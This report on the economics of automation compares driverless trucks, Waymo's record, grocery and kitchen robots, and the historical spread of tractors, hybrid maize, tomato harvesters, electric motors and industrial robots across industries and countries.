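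Driverless trucks would have little effect on the price of lettuce. A driver's pay and benefits come to about $1 a mile, so a driverless truck carrying 18 tonnes for 1,500 miles would save about $1,500, or 8 cents a kilogram, before the cost of the self-driving system.

California, which grows much of America's produce, has been slower than most states to allow driverless trucks. In August 2026 it issued its first permits to test heavy autonomous trucks, to Aurora and Kodiak. Popa (2026), in *California's first self-driving trucks are already testing*, reports that the Teamsters, a union that represents many truck drivers, had sued days earlier to have the rules repealed. Companies must first test with a driver on board, so the permits do not yet save any labour.

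To get paid work, Kodiak turned from motorways to the less ambitious task of hauling sand for oil wells on roads with little other traffic. It had about 35 trucks doing this in 2025. It now wants to return to motorways. By September 2026 it had completed 93 per cent of its safety case, the evidence that a system is safe enough to use, and planned to launch driverless long-distance trucking by the end of the year, according to Heavy Duty Trucking's *Kodiak* (2026).

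Driverless trucks are best suited to routes between large warehouses, where staff at each end load and unload. A driver who delivers to restaurants may spend much of the day wheeling cases down ramps and into cellars, and someone would still have to do that work if the truck drove itself.

### What Waymo's record adds

Waymo's driverless taxis have covered about 600 times as many miles as Aurora's trucks, so they provide much better evidence about driving without a human driver. Waymo's own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026 found that its cars had 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers (Fortune, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...*, 2026). Injury crashes are common enough to make the comparison meaningful over this distance.

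On 11 November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. Several had driven into a construction closure, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said nobody was hurt. It then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide, for the second time that year, but its cars continued to give more than half a million rides a week on city streets. By the end of the month it had issued two safety recalls, one of which had no fix yet, according to Carscoops' *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026).

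Regulators may suddenly suspend a whole driverless fleet even if its average record is good, because one software fault can affect many places at once, as with chatbot advice to farmers. After a dangerous error by a human driver, the police stop only that driver. A supermarket that relied on driverless trucks for most of its deliveries could therefore lose all those trucks on the same afternoon. Waymo could pause freeway rides because its cars had other roads to use, but a truck between Dallas and El Paso has no practical alternative to the freeway. Supermarkets would need spare drivers or more stock in their warehouses, at least until suspensions became rare.

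### Shops and online groceries

Shops have the largest wage bill in the grocery chain. Their best-known labour-saving machine is the self-checkout, which needs no robot arm because the shopper finds the barcode, turns the packet and bags it. It also relies on the shopper's honesty. In 2024 the discount chain Dollar General removed self-checkouts from about 12,000 of its roughly 20,000 shops to reduce losses from theft and unscanned goods. Most large supermarkets have kept theirs, often with item limits or more staff to watch.

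Amazon tried to eliminate the checkout with Just Walk Out, a system that used cameras and shelf sensors to work out what each shopper had taken. The Information reported that in 2022 human reviewers had to check about 700 of every 1,000 sales, a figure Amazon disputed. In 2024 Amazon withdrew the system from its larger American supermarkets and offered trolleys that scan the goods instead. Small shops that sell fewer products, such as those in stadiums, still use the system.

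Filling shelves has been hard to automate because staff handle thousands of products in aisles full of customers. One exception is a robot made by the Japanese company Telexistence, which restocks drinks in more than 300 convenience shops. It slides bottles and cans into the fridge from behind, where no customers walk. Rest of World reported in 2025 that workers in Manila each monitored about 50 robots and took control remotely when one failed, about 4 per cent of the time. One worker can therefore cover many shops, but can correct only mistakes that don't need someone on site.

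Online orders let a grocer move picking from the shop to a building designed for machines. The British company Ocado stores groceries in stacks of crates beneath a metal grid. Robots drive along the grid, lift out the crates and bring them to people or robotic arms that pack the orders. The system works, but a large site needs many orders to cover its cost. The American supermarket chain Kroger planned 20 Ocado sites in 2018 and later opened eight. In November 2025 it announced that it would close three of them and recorded a charge of about $2.6 billion on its automated network. It decided to fill more orders from its shops, which are closer to customers and already paid for.

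Putting so much of a grocer's stock in one building also makes faults more expensive. In 2019 a fire that began at a robot's charging point destroyed Ocado's warehouse in Andover, in southern England.

### Restaurant kitchens

Few hospitality robots cook. Most guide people, provide information or allow someone to be present by video, according to the International Federation of Robotics.

Cooking robots have a poor commercial record. Zume, a Californian company that raised more than $400 million, used robots to make pizzas and planned to bake them in moving trucks, but the melted cheese slid off. Zume stopped making pizza in 2020 and closed in 2023.

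Machines that portion food have done better. The American salad chain Sweetgreen bought the robotics company Spyce in 2021 and developed a line that drops measured ingredients into bowls on a conveyor. Staff still wash, chop and cook the ingredients and add delicate toppings. Sweetgreen has reported labour savings of about 7 per cent of sales, which is about $200,000 a year for a restaurant with annual sales of $2.9 million. A machine costing around $500,000 would pay for itself there in two and a half years, but would take much longer in a restaurant with low sales. In 2025 Sweetgreen agreed to sell Spyce to the food company Wonder for $186 million, while continuing to use the machines.

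### Which obstacles better AI could remove

Most of the work that has been automated differs from the rest in four ways: the goods are uniform, the company controls the space, the machine can work many hours a year, and an error costs little.

| Task | Uniform goods | Controlled space | Hours of use | Cost of an error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottling | Yes | Yes | Long | A rejected bottle |
| Moving warehouse shelves | Yes, the shelves are identical | Yes | Long | A short delay |
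| Picking mixed groceries | No | Yes | Long | A broken or wrong item |
| Cutting beef | No | Yes | Long | Wasted meat |
| Long-distance driving | Hardly matters | No | Long | Possibly several deaths |
| Restaurant cooking | No | Partly | Short, at mealtimes | A remade dish, or an allergic reaction |

Better AI helps most by letting robots recognise and handle unfamiliar packets, so that goods no longer need to be uniform. This makes grocery picking the most likely of these tasks to change soon, since the other conditions for automating it are already favourable and picking a wrong item costs little. Beef cutting could follow if robots also gain a good sense of touch. Driving depends more on handling rare events, so even a better model needs many miles on the road before regulators and insurers can trust it.

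AI can do much less about idle time. A restaurant that is busy for four hours a day gives a robot about 1,460 hours of useful work a year. At Agility's price of $100,000 a year, that comes to $68 an hour, even if the robot cooks as fast as a person. The robot would have to become much cheaper, or clean and prepare food between meals. Restaurants could also move more cooking to central kitchens that run all day, where machines could work longer hours, and restaurant staff would only reheat and serve the food.

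## How long tractors and other farm machines took to spread

Even a machine that works and pays for itself can take decades to spread. American farmers could buy petrol tractors in the early 1900s, yet in 1940 fewer than a quarter of farms had one. Economists disagree about whether farmers were slow to buy tractors or sensibly waited until tractors were worth buying. The answer matters for forecasts about AI, because better machines would lead farmers who are sensibly waiting to buy sooner, but would do much less to overcome habit or a lack of credit.

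### Two ways of counting tractors

Olmstead and Rhode (2001), in *Reshaping the Landscape*, measured the tractor's spread by the share of farms that had one and by tractors' share of the total pulling power of farm tractors, horses and mules.

| Year | Farms with a tractor, % | Farms with horses or mules, % | Tractors' share of farm horsepower, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1920 | 3.6 | about 93 | 10.8 |
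| 1930 | 13.5 | 79.9 | 40.0 |
| 1940 | 23.1 | 71.5 | 64.8 |
| 1950 | 46.9 | 54.0 | 87.7 |
| 1959 (horsepower: 1960) | 72.3 | 30.6 | 96.6 |

By 1969, 80.8 per cent of farms had a tractor. The share of farms with a tractor differs so much from tractors' share of horsepower because larger farms bought tractors first and one tractor had the power of many horses. Suppose two farms in ten each own a 20-horsepower tractor, six each own two horses of one horsepower apiece, and two have neither. Only 20 per cent have a tractor, but tractors supply 40 of the 52 horsepower, or 77 per cent.

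Counting the farms that owned tractors also misses those that hired machines. About a quarter of farms in 1940 had neither a tractor nor a working animal, and Olmstead and Rhode think many of them paid contractors to do the work.

Tractors replaced horses and also added a lot of power to farms. Between 1920 and 1940, the total pulling power of tractors rose about tenfold, while that of horses and mules fell by only about a third.

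Tractors spread much faster on the plains than in the South. In 1940, 44.7 per cent of farms had one in the West North Central states, which stretch from Missouri and Kansas to the Canadian border, compared with 3.6 per cent in Kentucky, Tennessee, Alabama and Mississippi. Early tractors could plough large wheat fields but could not weed between rows of growing cotton, and southern farms were often small. Cotton also needed many people to pick it in the autumn. This discouraged landowners from using tractors in spring, because if they let workers go then, they might not be able to hire the workers back for the harvest.

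Southern farmers could also buy cheap horses. Horse prices fell across the country as northern farms and cities gave up their animals. In the four southern states, they halved between 1920 and 1925, when only 1.3 per cent of farms there had a tractor. Caterpillar dealers in California took horses in part exchange and shipped them to the South to reduce the supply at home.

### Jobs that early tractors could not do

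In 1940 four-fifths of the farms with tractors also kept horses or mules, mainly because tractors could not yet do every job. The first commercial models weighed 20,000 to 30,000 pounds (9 to 14 tonnes), according to Steckel and White (2012), in *Engines of Growth*. They could plough hard, dry ground and power a threshing machine, but farms still needed horses for weeding, hauling and pulling harvest machinery. Manufacturers removed these limits one at a time:

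- In 1917 Ford introduced the Fordson, a small, mass-produced tractor that sold for under $1,000.
- In 1924 the Farmall could drive between rows of growing crops and pass engine power directly to the machine behind it.
- From 1927 Deere offered a power lift, which raised the plough or other tool before each turn.
- From 1932 rubber tyres made tractors useful for hauling and for travelling between distant fields.

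Farmers took up the better tractor designs quickly. General-purpose tractors like the Farmall rose from 38 per cent of tractor sales in 1935 to 85 per cent in 1940, and within six years of the first rubber tyres, 95 per cent of new tractors had them. A general dislike of new machines is therefore unlikely to explain the tractor's slow spread. Olmstead and Rhode conclude that by the early 1940s most farms no longer needed horses.

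Farm size also mattered, because a small farm has fewer acres over which to spread the cost of a tractor. Comparing states over time, Olmstead and Rhode estimate that 10 per cent more cropland per farm raised the odds of owning a tractor (the number of farms with tractors divided by the number without) by about 8 per cent. But farms did not grow enough for this to explain much. Measured in log odds, larger farms account for about 8 per cent of the rise in ownership between 1920 and 1960, and the falling cost of tractors and fuel relative to wages accounts for another 22 per cent. Most of the rest is change over time that the analysis does not break down, which includes better tractors and wider knowledge of them.

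Some small farmers found ways to make a tractor pay. In Illinois in 1916, about a third of the owners who called their tractors profitable had taken on more land, 120 acres on average. Between 1915 and 1922, at least 40 per cent of tractors did some paid work on other farms. Small farmers probably borrowed on worse terms than large ones, but manufacturers sold tractors on credit. Supporters of the horse complained that local banks accepted tractors but not horses as security for loans.

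### Replacing horses that could still work

A farmer with healthy horses had already paid for them, so buying a tractor made sense only if its cost, minus what the horses would sell for, was less than the cost of feeding and looking after them. Adjusted for inflation, a grown horse was worth less than half as much in 1925 as in 1915. Cheaper horses and feed made it less expensive to keep farming with animals for a few more years.

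Replacement takes time even when every buyer has switched to the new machine. Suppose a county has 1,500 horses, spread evenly by age, and each works for 15 years. One hundred retire each year, and farmers replace each of them with a tractor. After five years 1,000 horses are still at work, after ten years 500, and after 15 years none. A count of working horses in the fifth year might therefore lead someone to underestimate how many farmers now choose tractors.

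American purchases changed similarly. By the mid-1920s, horses and mules made up only 15 to 30 per cent of the new horsepower that farms acquired in most years, though they still supplied most of the power in use. Breeders compared the price of a grown horse with the cost of raising one. Olmstead and Rhode estimate that a permanent 10 per cent fall in the ratio of price to cost reduced the proportion of foals by roughly 7 to 9 per cent. With fewer foals, the average age of horses and mules rose from about 9 years in 1923 to more than 12.5 in 1935.

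The working life of horses cannot explain the whole delay, however. If every horse worked for 15 years and farmers had stopped replacing them in 1925, none would have been left in 1940. But animals still supplied 35 per cent of farm power that year. Breeding never stopped, and it recovered slightly in the 1930s, when the Great Depression reduced tractor sales.

### A model in which nobody delays

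Several studies had concluded that farmers were too slow to adopt tractors. In one of them, Sally Clarke found that for every Corn Belt farmer who owned a tractor in 1929, another should have bought one but had not. Manuelli and Seshadri, in *Frictionless Technology Diffusion*, tested whether a model in which farmers made no such mistakes could produce the same slow spread.

In Manuelli and Seshadri's model, farms rent tractors, horses and land and choose the most profitable combination each year. The model leaves out credit limits, time spent learning and the problem of having to buy a whole tractor for a small field. Pulling power comes either from tractors and their drivers or from horses and their handlers. The choice between them depends on prices and on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. Manuelli and Seshadri estimate it at about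 5.5 between tractor power and horse power, so each can readily replace the other. It is 1.7 between tractors and labour but only 1.1 between horses and labour. When wages rise, farms therefore switch to tractors, because horses take more labour to work and cannot replace labour as easily as tractors can.

Manuelli and Seshadri then put the actual prices, wages and interest rates into the model. Their index of tractor quality more than doubled between 1920 and 1955, while the price of an average tractor rose only modestly. Farm wages, adjusted for inflation, stagnated until about 1930, halved by 1934 and doubled between 1940 and 1950. With these figures, the model closely matches the actual number of tractors. Holding wages at their 1910 level puts the model's count about 30 per cent below the actual number in the late 1950s, and holding quality at its 1910 level puts it far below in every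 decade.

These results are good evidence that farmers had sound reasons for most of the delay, because horses remained competitive while labour was cheap and tractors worked poorly. They do not rule out problems with credit or information. Manuelli and Seshadri set some of the model's parameters to match the stocks of tractors and horses in 1910 and 1960, so the model is better judged by how well it fits the years in between. After 1940, horses disappear faster in the model than they did on farms, as would be expected if farmers kept animals they already owned.

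The two studies also disagree about whether falling horse prices delayed the tractor. Olmstead and Rhode think they did, particularly in the South. Manuelli and Seshadri find that holding horse prices at their 1910 level changes almost nothing in their model, because a horse's price is a small part of the cost of working with it. But the model treats the country as a single farm sector, so it could miss a delay in one region.

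The model also takes the slow improvement of tractors as given. After the first commercial tractors in 1902, manufacturers took about three decades to develop a design that could do most farm jobs. If AI helped engineers improve robots faster, it could remove much of the delay that Manuelli and Seshadri describe, though farmers would still have reason to keep older machines that worked.

### Effects on workers, land and national income

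Olmstead and Rhode estimate that by 1960 the tractor saved at least 3.44 billion hours of farm work a year in the United States, equal to the work of 1.7 million people. That saving accounts for 27 per cent of the fall in farm employment since 1910. They also calculate that without tractors the country would have had at least 956,000 more farms in 1960.

The effect on land was just as large, because tractors replaced animals that had to be fed. A farm horse ate the crops from about three acres a year. Feed for horses and mules, including those in cities and mines, took up 93 million acres in 1915 and only 5 million in 1960. Farmers could use the freed land to grow food for people and other livestock. Replacing farm workers with robots would not free land in this way, because the workers would still need food.

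To value these changes, Steckel and White imagined the American economy of 1954 without tractors or the combines and mechanical pickers that depended on the same engines. Farmers would have had to harvest about 53 million more acres, largely to feed horses, and the farm workforce would have been 14.4 million instead of 6.0 million. Steckel and White valued the labour of the extra 8.4 million workers at $27.8 billion, based on 2,000 hours a year at $1.65 an hour, the average wage in goods-producing industries. Smaller adjustments for exports, crop stocks, pasture and fuel bring the total saving to $29.2 billion, or 8.0 per cent of gross national product.

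The estimated gain depends heavily on how many workers the machines replaced. Steckel and White assume that a farm without tractors would have needed as many workers per acre in 1954 as in 1909. Olmstead and Rhode estimate that tractors saved 3.44 billion hours of work, which at the same wage are worth only $5.7 billion, or 1.6 per cent of national product. That figure is probably too low, because it leaves out the work of growing feed for horses and does not credit tractors with the harvest machines that spread after 1944. Even a gain of 8 per cent, spread over the 44 years from 1910, adds less than 0.2 percentage points a year to economic growth.

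### Hybrid maize

Hybrid maize, which breeders produce by crossing different lines, spread much faster than the tractor. Griliches (1957), in *Hybrid Corn*, described its spread in each American district with an S-shaped logistic curve. If *P* is the share of maize land planted with hybrids in year *t*, the curve is

*P* = *K* / (1 + *e*^(−(*a* + *bt*)))

Here *K* is the ceiling, the share at which the spread stops; *b* is the slope, or speed; and *a* determines when the spread begins. The share rises from 12 to 88 per cent of the ceiling in four years if the slope is 1 and in eight years if it is 0.5.

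The starting dates differed because breeders had to develop suitable hybrids for each area. Griliches (1960) reports in *Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation* that parts of Iowa had planted 10 per cent of their maize land with hybrids by 1936, while parts of Alabama did not reach that share until after 1948. Southern farmers could hardly have switched much earlier, since few good hybrids for the South existed before the mid-1940s. Seed companies had begun in the areas where they expected to sell the most.

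Once farmers could buy suitable hybrid maize seed, they switched fastest where it was most profitable. Hybrids yielded about 15 to 20 per cent more almost everywhere, so the gain in bushels was larger on good land. A 15 per cent increase adds 7.5 bushels to an acre that yields 50, but only 3 to an acre that yields 20. In the dry western parts of Nebraska, Kansas and South Dakota, hybrids stopped spreading at 30 to 60 per cent of maize land, because the seed was not profitable on poorer fields without irrigation.

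Farmers were cautious, and almost none switched all their maize to hybrids the first time they planted them. But seed is easy to test. A farmer could sow a few acres of hybrids, compare the harvests in autumn and switch the rest of the crop the following spring, with no old equipment to write off.

### California's tomato harvester

California's tomato growers switched from hand picking to machines within a few years in the 1960s, but preparing for the switch took much longer. According to Miyao and Hartsough (2010), the plant breeder Jack Hanna began decades earlier to select tomatoes that ripened together and could survive rough handling. They had to ripen together because a machine would harvest a field in a single pass, whereas workers had often picked the same field several times. By 1949 the engineer Coby Lorenzen and his colleagues had joined the effort.

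de la Peña (2013) describes the failures that followed. Some tomatoes burst against the blades that cut the stalks, while others would not come off the vine and turned to sauce inside the machine. Well into the 1950s, few people in the industry took the project seriously.

Growers then had plenty of workers through the Bracero programme, which brought almost half a million Mexicans a year to do seasonal work on American farms. In 1962 the US government greatly raised the wage that farmers had to pay these workers, and it ended the programme at the end of 1964. *Contradictory Impacts*, an article from The Henry Ford, a museum in Michigan, reports that 25 machines picked about 0.5 per cent of California's tomato crop in 1961. Between 1965 and 1966 the number of machines rose from 250 to 512 and their share of the crop from 20 to 70 per cent. By 1970 their share was 99.9 per cent. Vegetable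 Growers News' *Decades of development lead to mechanization of agriculture* (2016) puts the machine-picked share of tomatoes grown for processing at about 25 per cent in 1965 and 95 per cent in 1970.

About 500 machines were enough for most of the state's crop, and manufacturers could build that many in a few seasons. By comparison, American farms had more than 4.5 million tractors by 1960.

The labour shortage clearly made growers adopt the machine sooner, but it helped that the machine was already available. Clemens, Lewis and Postel (2017), in *Immigration Restrictions as Active Labor Market Policy*, compared states that had employed many Bracero workers with states that had employed none. The most dependent states lost about a third of their hired seasonal labour, yet farm wages and employment followed similar paths in both groups. Farmers adopted machines where suitable ones existed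 and otherwise changed what they grew.

For many crops, no good machine existed. *Alternatives Immigrant Labor*, from the Center for Immigration Studies, which argues for lower immigration, reports that harvest labour per acre across all horticultural crops had fallen by only 20 per cent by 1976. Tomatoes for canning were unusually well suited to machine harvesting because bruises do not matter in a sauce.

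Interest in replacing the remaining pickers later weakened. *Innovations for a Shrinking Agricultural Workforce*, in *Choices*, explains that immigrant workers remained plentiful until fairly recently, so farms had little reason to invest in machines. Opponents of the machines also sued the University of California in 1979 for spending public money on the tomato harvester.

### Satellite-guided steering

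Tractors that steer by satellite, with a driver still in the cab, leave fewer gaps and cover less ground twice, which saves fuel, seed and chemicals. *Precision Agriculture in the Digital Era* (McFadden, Njuki and Griffin, 2023) reports that American farmers used satellite guidance on 5.3 per cent of their maize area in 2001 and 58.4 per cent in 2016. By 2019 they used it on 64.5 per cent of the cotton area and 72.9 per cent of the sorghum area.

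Soil maps have spread much less, even though farmers had them in the 1990s. In 2016 farmers used them on only 21.5 per cent of the maize area. Terry Griffin, who co-wrote the report, told K-State Research and Extension (2023) that the ability to use automated guidance comes with the machine. But a soil map is useful only if someone works out what to do differently in each part of the field. Manufacturers also increasingly include precision equipment as standard, so a farmer who needs a new tractor may get guidance without deciding separately to buy it.

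Large farms are well ahead of small ones in using automatic steering, as they were with the first tractors. The USDA Economic Research Service's *Precision agriculture use increases with farm size and varies widely by technology* reports that 70 per cent of large-scale crop farms and 52 per cent of midsize farms used it in 2023. Agriculture Dive reports 9 per cent for small farms. Large-scale farms have an annual income of at least $1 million before expenses, and small ones have less than $350,000.

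Guidance has become widespread without yet leading to much driverless work. Most farm suppliers surveyed by CropLife (2026) reported that farmers in their areas used guidance on the majority of the land, while use of newer tools such as driverless grain carts was mostly still below 10 per cent.

### Why some technologies spread faster

One way to compare these cases is to measure how long each technology took to go from 10 to 90 per cent use.

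| Technology | What the percentage measures | Years from 10 to 90 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| Tomato harvester | California's tomato crop | About 3 to 5 |
| Hybrid maize | Maize land in each area | 4 to 12 |
| Satellite-guided steering | US maize land | About 20 |
| Tractor | Farm horsepower | About 30 |
| Tractor | Farms | More than 40 |

Manuelli and Seshadri calculated the range for hybrid maize from Griliches's estimates. The tomato figure uses interpolated values for the years between the published numbers. The steering figure is based on the assumption that the trend from 2001 to 2016 continues along a logistic curve towards 100 per cent.

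Measuring from 10 per cent leaves out the early stage, which was long even for the fastest technologies. Tractors took about 18 years to get from the first commercial sales to 10 per cent of farm horsepower. Hybrid maize took about as long to get from the 1918 breeding method to 10 per cent of the land in the leading areas, and the tomato harvester took about 15 years from the start of engineering work. These starting points are not strictly comparable, but in each case inventors or breeders spent many years making the technology good enough for ordinary farms. AI could plausibly shorten this stage by helping with design and testing, although plant breeders would still have to wait for each generation to grow.

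The later stage was fast for hybrid maize and the tomato harvester because farmers did not have to wait for an older machine to wear out. Maize growers bought seed every year anyway, and tomato growers were replacing seasonal workers who had already gone. Tractors spread more slowly because farms already had about 20 million working animals, whose jobs tractors could take over only gradually. Similarly, a dairy farmer whose milking parlour still works has less reason to buy a milking robot.

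Fruit-picking robots would mostly replace hand labour, as the tomato harvester did. But an apple grower may have to replant the orchard to suit the robots, while tomato growers could sow a suitable variety the following spring.

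## How long machines took to spread in other industries and in poorer countries

Electric motors worked in the 1880s, but American manufacturers got most of the benefit only in the 1920s, after they had rebuilt their factories. An apple grower who must replant an orchard to suit robots faces the same problem.

### Electric motors in factories

In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned metal shafts that hung from the ceiling along the length of each floor, and leather belts carried the power down to the machines. Devine (1983) explains in *From Shafts to Wires* that every shaft turned all day, no matter how few machines were in use, and that one breakdown could stop a whole room. The machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts, even if another order would have suited the work better.

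Manufacturers moved to electricity in stages:

1. From 1883 some owners replaced the steam engine with a motor and kept all the shafts and belts. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, a single motor drove 1,200 looms.
2. From the later 1890s, factories began to use several motors, each turning a short shaft for one group of machines.
3. Eventually each machine had its own motor. Without overhead shafts, owners could put up lighter, single-storey buildings and arrange the machines in the order of the work.

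In 1990 the economic historian Paul David used the slow electrification of factories to explain why computers had done so little for productivity. The electric lamp appeared in 1879 and the first central power stations in 1881, yet around 1900 electric motors supplied less than 5 per cent of the power that drove factory machinery (David, quoted in Pethokoukis, 2023, *The dynamo, the computer, and ChatGPT*). Their share was just over 50 per cent in 1919 and nearly 80 per cent in 1929 (David and Wright, 1999, *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*). A logistic curve through those figures takes about 30 years to go from 10 to 90 per cent, about as long as the tractor's share of farm horsepower took.

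David's main explanation was that it did not pay to replace steam-powered plants that still worked. Architects and engineers also had to learn to design electric factories for many industries. Electricity from the grid became much cheaper only after about 1914, when large regional utilities took over from small local ones.

The gain was large when it came. Total factor productivity (output per unit of labour and capital combined) in American manufacturing had grown by less than 1 per cent a year for three decades, but it grew by more than 5 per cent a year between 1919 and 1929. Growth sped up in 13 of 14 major industry groups, which suggests a common cause. Factories also began to get more out of their buildings and equipment. In the figures Devine uses, output per unit of capital halved between 1879 and 1919, then rose by about half in ten years.

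Higher wages, as well as electricity, helped to raise manufacturing productivity in the 1920s. David and Wright point out that the United States restricted immigration at about the same time, and that industrial wages, adjusted for inflation, were 50 to 70 per cent higher after 1920 than a decade earlier. Factory owners therefore had a new reason to save labour just as they learned how. Farm productivity rose by only 14 per cent over the decade, compared with 76 per cent in manufacturing, and about nine in ten farms still had no mains electricity in 1930.

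### Industrial robots since 1961

General Motors put the first industrial robot to work in 1961, at a plant in New Jersey, where it lifted hot metal parts out of a casting machine. Factories had 5 million robots in 2025, according to *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (International Federation of Robotics (IFR), 2026). They installed 603,000 that year, 59 per cent of them in China. They had installed 254,000 in 2015, according to *'Europe is moving ahead more slowly'* (Popa, 2026), so installations have grown by about 9 per cent a year.

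Most of these robots go to a few industries. The table uses the 2024 figures from Müller (2025), in *World Robotics 2025*.

| Industry | Robots installed in 2024 | Share, % |
|---|---|---|
| Electrical goods and electronics | 128,899 | 24 |
| Cars | 126,088 | 23 |
| Metal and machinery | 88,777 | 16 |
| Plastics and chemicals | 26,491 | 5 |
| Food and drink | 20,792 | 4 |
| All others | 77,752 | 14 |
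| Not known | 73,277 | 14 |

The food industry is more automated than its 4 per cent share of robots suggests, because the IFR counts only reprogrammable arms that move in at least three directions. This leaves out most bottling lines and flour mills. But factories need reprogrammable arms to handle varied items, and food companies have bought few of them.

Their purchases also vary a lot from year to year. The world's food factories installed 42 per cent more robots in 2024 than in 2023, and China accounted for about two-thirds of the increase. Chinese food companies installed 8,900, a rise of 86 per cent, according to IFR (2025). In 2025 their installations fell by 37 per cent. IFR's *US Robot Industry Returns to Double Digit Growth* reports that American food companies' installations rose by 30 per cent that year, to about 3,000. One year's jump is therefore weak evidence that food factories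 have begun to automate quickly.

Most manufacturers still don't use robots, sixty-five years after the first one was introduced. There are 152 robots for every 10,000 manufacturing employees worldwide, compared with 1,066 in South Korea (IFR, 2026). South Korea makes a lot of cars and electronics, so a country that mostly processes food would not need as many.

Price explains only part of this. A robot arm also needs grippers, cameras, safety barriers and a program. Müller notes that small firms often lack the engineers to put these together. These firms depend on system integrators, specialists who are often in short supply. Binder adds that programming an older robot's movements by hand was very expensive. A car maker can spread that expense over years of building the same model, but a ready-meal factory that often changes its recipes cannot.

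### Driverless trucks in mines

Driverless vehicles came into use in open-pit mines long before they did on public roads. The Japanese manufacturer Komatsu put driverless haul trucks into regular service at a Chilean copper mine in 2008, and Rio Tinto began testing them at its iron ore mines in Western Australia the same year.

Mines suit driverless trucks well. The company controls every road, keeps the public out and can fit a transmitter to each staff vehicle so that the trucks' software can track it. Mine trucks run day and night all year, so each one would otherwise need four or five drivers, and at a remote mine the company would also have to fly them in and house them. Rio Tinto reported that in 2017 each of its driverless trucks worked about 700 hours more than a truck with a driver, and that loading and haulage cost about 15 per cent less.

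The consultancy GlobalData counted only about 2,100 driverless haul trucks worldwide in mid-2024, out of tens of thousands of large mining trucks. A mine needs a reliable wireless network, detailed maps and new operating procedures before it can use driverless trucks. A small mine, or one with few years of ore left, may never recover the cost of these changes. Large haul trucks also last for a decade or more, so many mines still have trucks in good condition that need drivers.

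A feedlot or a large fenced orchard could copy some of these arrangements. But a mine's trucks earn money all year, while most crop machinery works for only a few weeks of it.

### Construction

Builders have gained better excavators, nail guns and factory-made roof frames since 1970. Yet Goolsbee and Syverson found in *The Strange and Awful Path of Productivity in the U.S. Construction Sector* (2023) that output per worker in American construction was more than 30 per cent lower in 2020 than in 1970. Part of the fall could be a mistake in measuring prices, because a house built today is better than one built in 1970. Goolsbee and Syverson checked this by counting houses built per worker, and that number had not risen either.

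One explanation is that builders stay too small to invest. D'Amico, Glaeser and colleagues (2024) argue that local planning rules limit the size of housing projects. A firm that builds ten houses at a time has little use for a factory that could make thousands, and it has to adapt its plans to each site and council. AI could help with the designs and applications, but builders would still have to wait for permits before they could use robot bricklayers.

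### Lags between countries

The cases so far come mostly from rich countries, but *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2008) estimates adoption lags for 15 technologies in 166 countries. An adoption lag is the time between a technology's invention and its arrival in a country. It is usually shorter than the diffusion lag, because arrival is only the start of the technology's spread.

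Records rarely give the year in which a country first used a technology, so Comin and Hobijn inferred it from the way use grew afterwards. In simplified form, their equation is

log of use = *a* + *bt* + *c* ln(*t* − *T*) + terms for national income

Here *t* is the current year and *T* is the year of adoption. The slope of ln(*t* − *T*) is 1/(*t* − *T*), which is 0.2 five years after adoption and 0.02 after fifty, so a country where use is still rising steeply probably adopted the technology recently. Comin and Hobijn estimated *b* and *c* from American data and then looked for the *T* that best fitted each of the other countries. For steam and motor ships, invented in 1788, their estimated adoption years were 1813 for the United States, 1868 for Argentina, 1901 for Japan and 1959 for Nigeria.

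Comin and Hobijn (2010) found that countries adopted a technology an average of 47 years after its invention, or 45 years in the published version of the paper. This lag fell by an average of 4.3 years for each decade later a technology was invented, and the trend was about as strong before 1950 as after it.

Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, extended the method to 31 technologies and found an average of 41 years. They also estimated how intensively developing countries, compared with advanced economies, use each technology once they have it.

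| Technology | Invented | Average lag, years | Intensity of use in developing countries, % of advanced economies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trucks | 1885 | 38 | 31 |
| Tractors | 1892 | 65 | 57 |
| Fertiliser | 1910 | 48 | 95 |
| Harvesters | 1912 | 35 | 22 |
| Solar power | 1954 | 56 | 81 |
| Electric cars | 1973 | 37 | 76 |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 | 50 |
| Wind power | 1978 | 23 | 99 |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 | 44 |
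| 4G mobile networks | 2009 | 2 | 135 |

Some of these lags are less reliable than they look. For at least half the countries, the estimated arrival date of both tractors and fertiliser is 1961, the year the United Nations' main series of farm statistics begins. The 65-year figure for tractors therefore probably reflects when the records start more than when tractors arrived. The 4G figure measures how many people live within reach of a signal, whether or not they own a phone. The lags also depend on the starting date chosen. Fink and colleagues date the electric car from a 1973 General Motors prototype, decades before batteries were good enough for most drivers.

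The newest technologies also have short lags partly because they are new. In data that end in 2023, a country cannot have waited more than 14 years for a technology invented in 2009, and countries still waiting for it do not raise the average. The long-run trend towards shorter lags is probably real, since it was visible before 1950. But the very short recent lags are all for digital technologies, and solar power, wind power and electric cars took much longer to spread.

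How much a country benefits from a technology has also come to depend less on when it arrives and more on how intensively it is used. *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere* (Comin and Mestieri, 2022) finds that adoption lags explain a significant part of the growing income gap between countries in the nineteenth century, while differences in intensity of use explain the gap that opened in the twentieth. Most developing countries have harvesters, for example, but use them about a fifth as intensively as advanced economies do.

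### Farm machines where labour is cheap

Low wages are the main reason many farms in Africa and South Asia use few machines. Suppose a tractor and driver cost $20 an hour and do the work of 20 people with hoes. If each person earns $3 an hour, the tractor saves the farmer $40 an hour. If each earns 50 cents, it costs $10 an hour more than the workers. The tractor works equally well in both cases, so better information or training would not change the decision of a farmer who pays the lower wage.

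Small plots add to the problem. The average Indian farm had 1.08 hectares in 2015–16, often in several pieces. A tractor that ploughs half a hectare an hour would finish such a farm in about two hours. If it needs 600 hours of work a year to pay for itself, it must plough 300 hectares, or nearly 280 farms of that size.

Machine-hire services get round this by letting many farms share one machine. In Bangladesh, floods and a cyclone in 1988 killed many of the oxen that pulled ploughs, and the government relaxed its restrictions on importing small engines. Traders brought in cheap two-wheeled tractors from China, which a driver steers from behind, and the buyers ploughed their neighbours' fields for a fee. By the 2010s machines prepared more than 80 per cent of the country's farmland, although plot size had not changed and only a small minority of farmers owned a machine.

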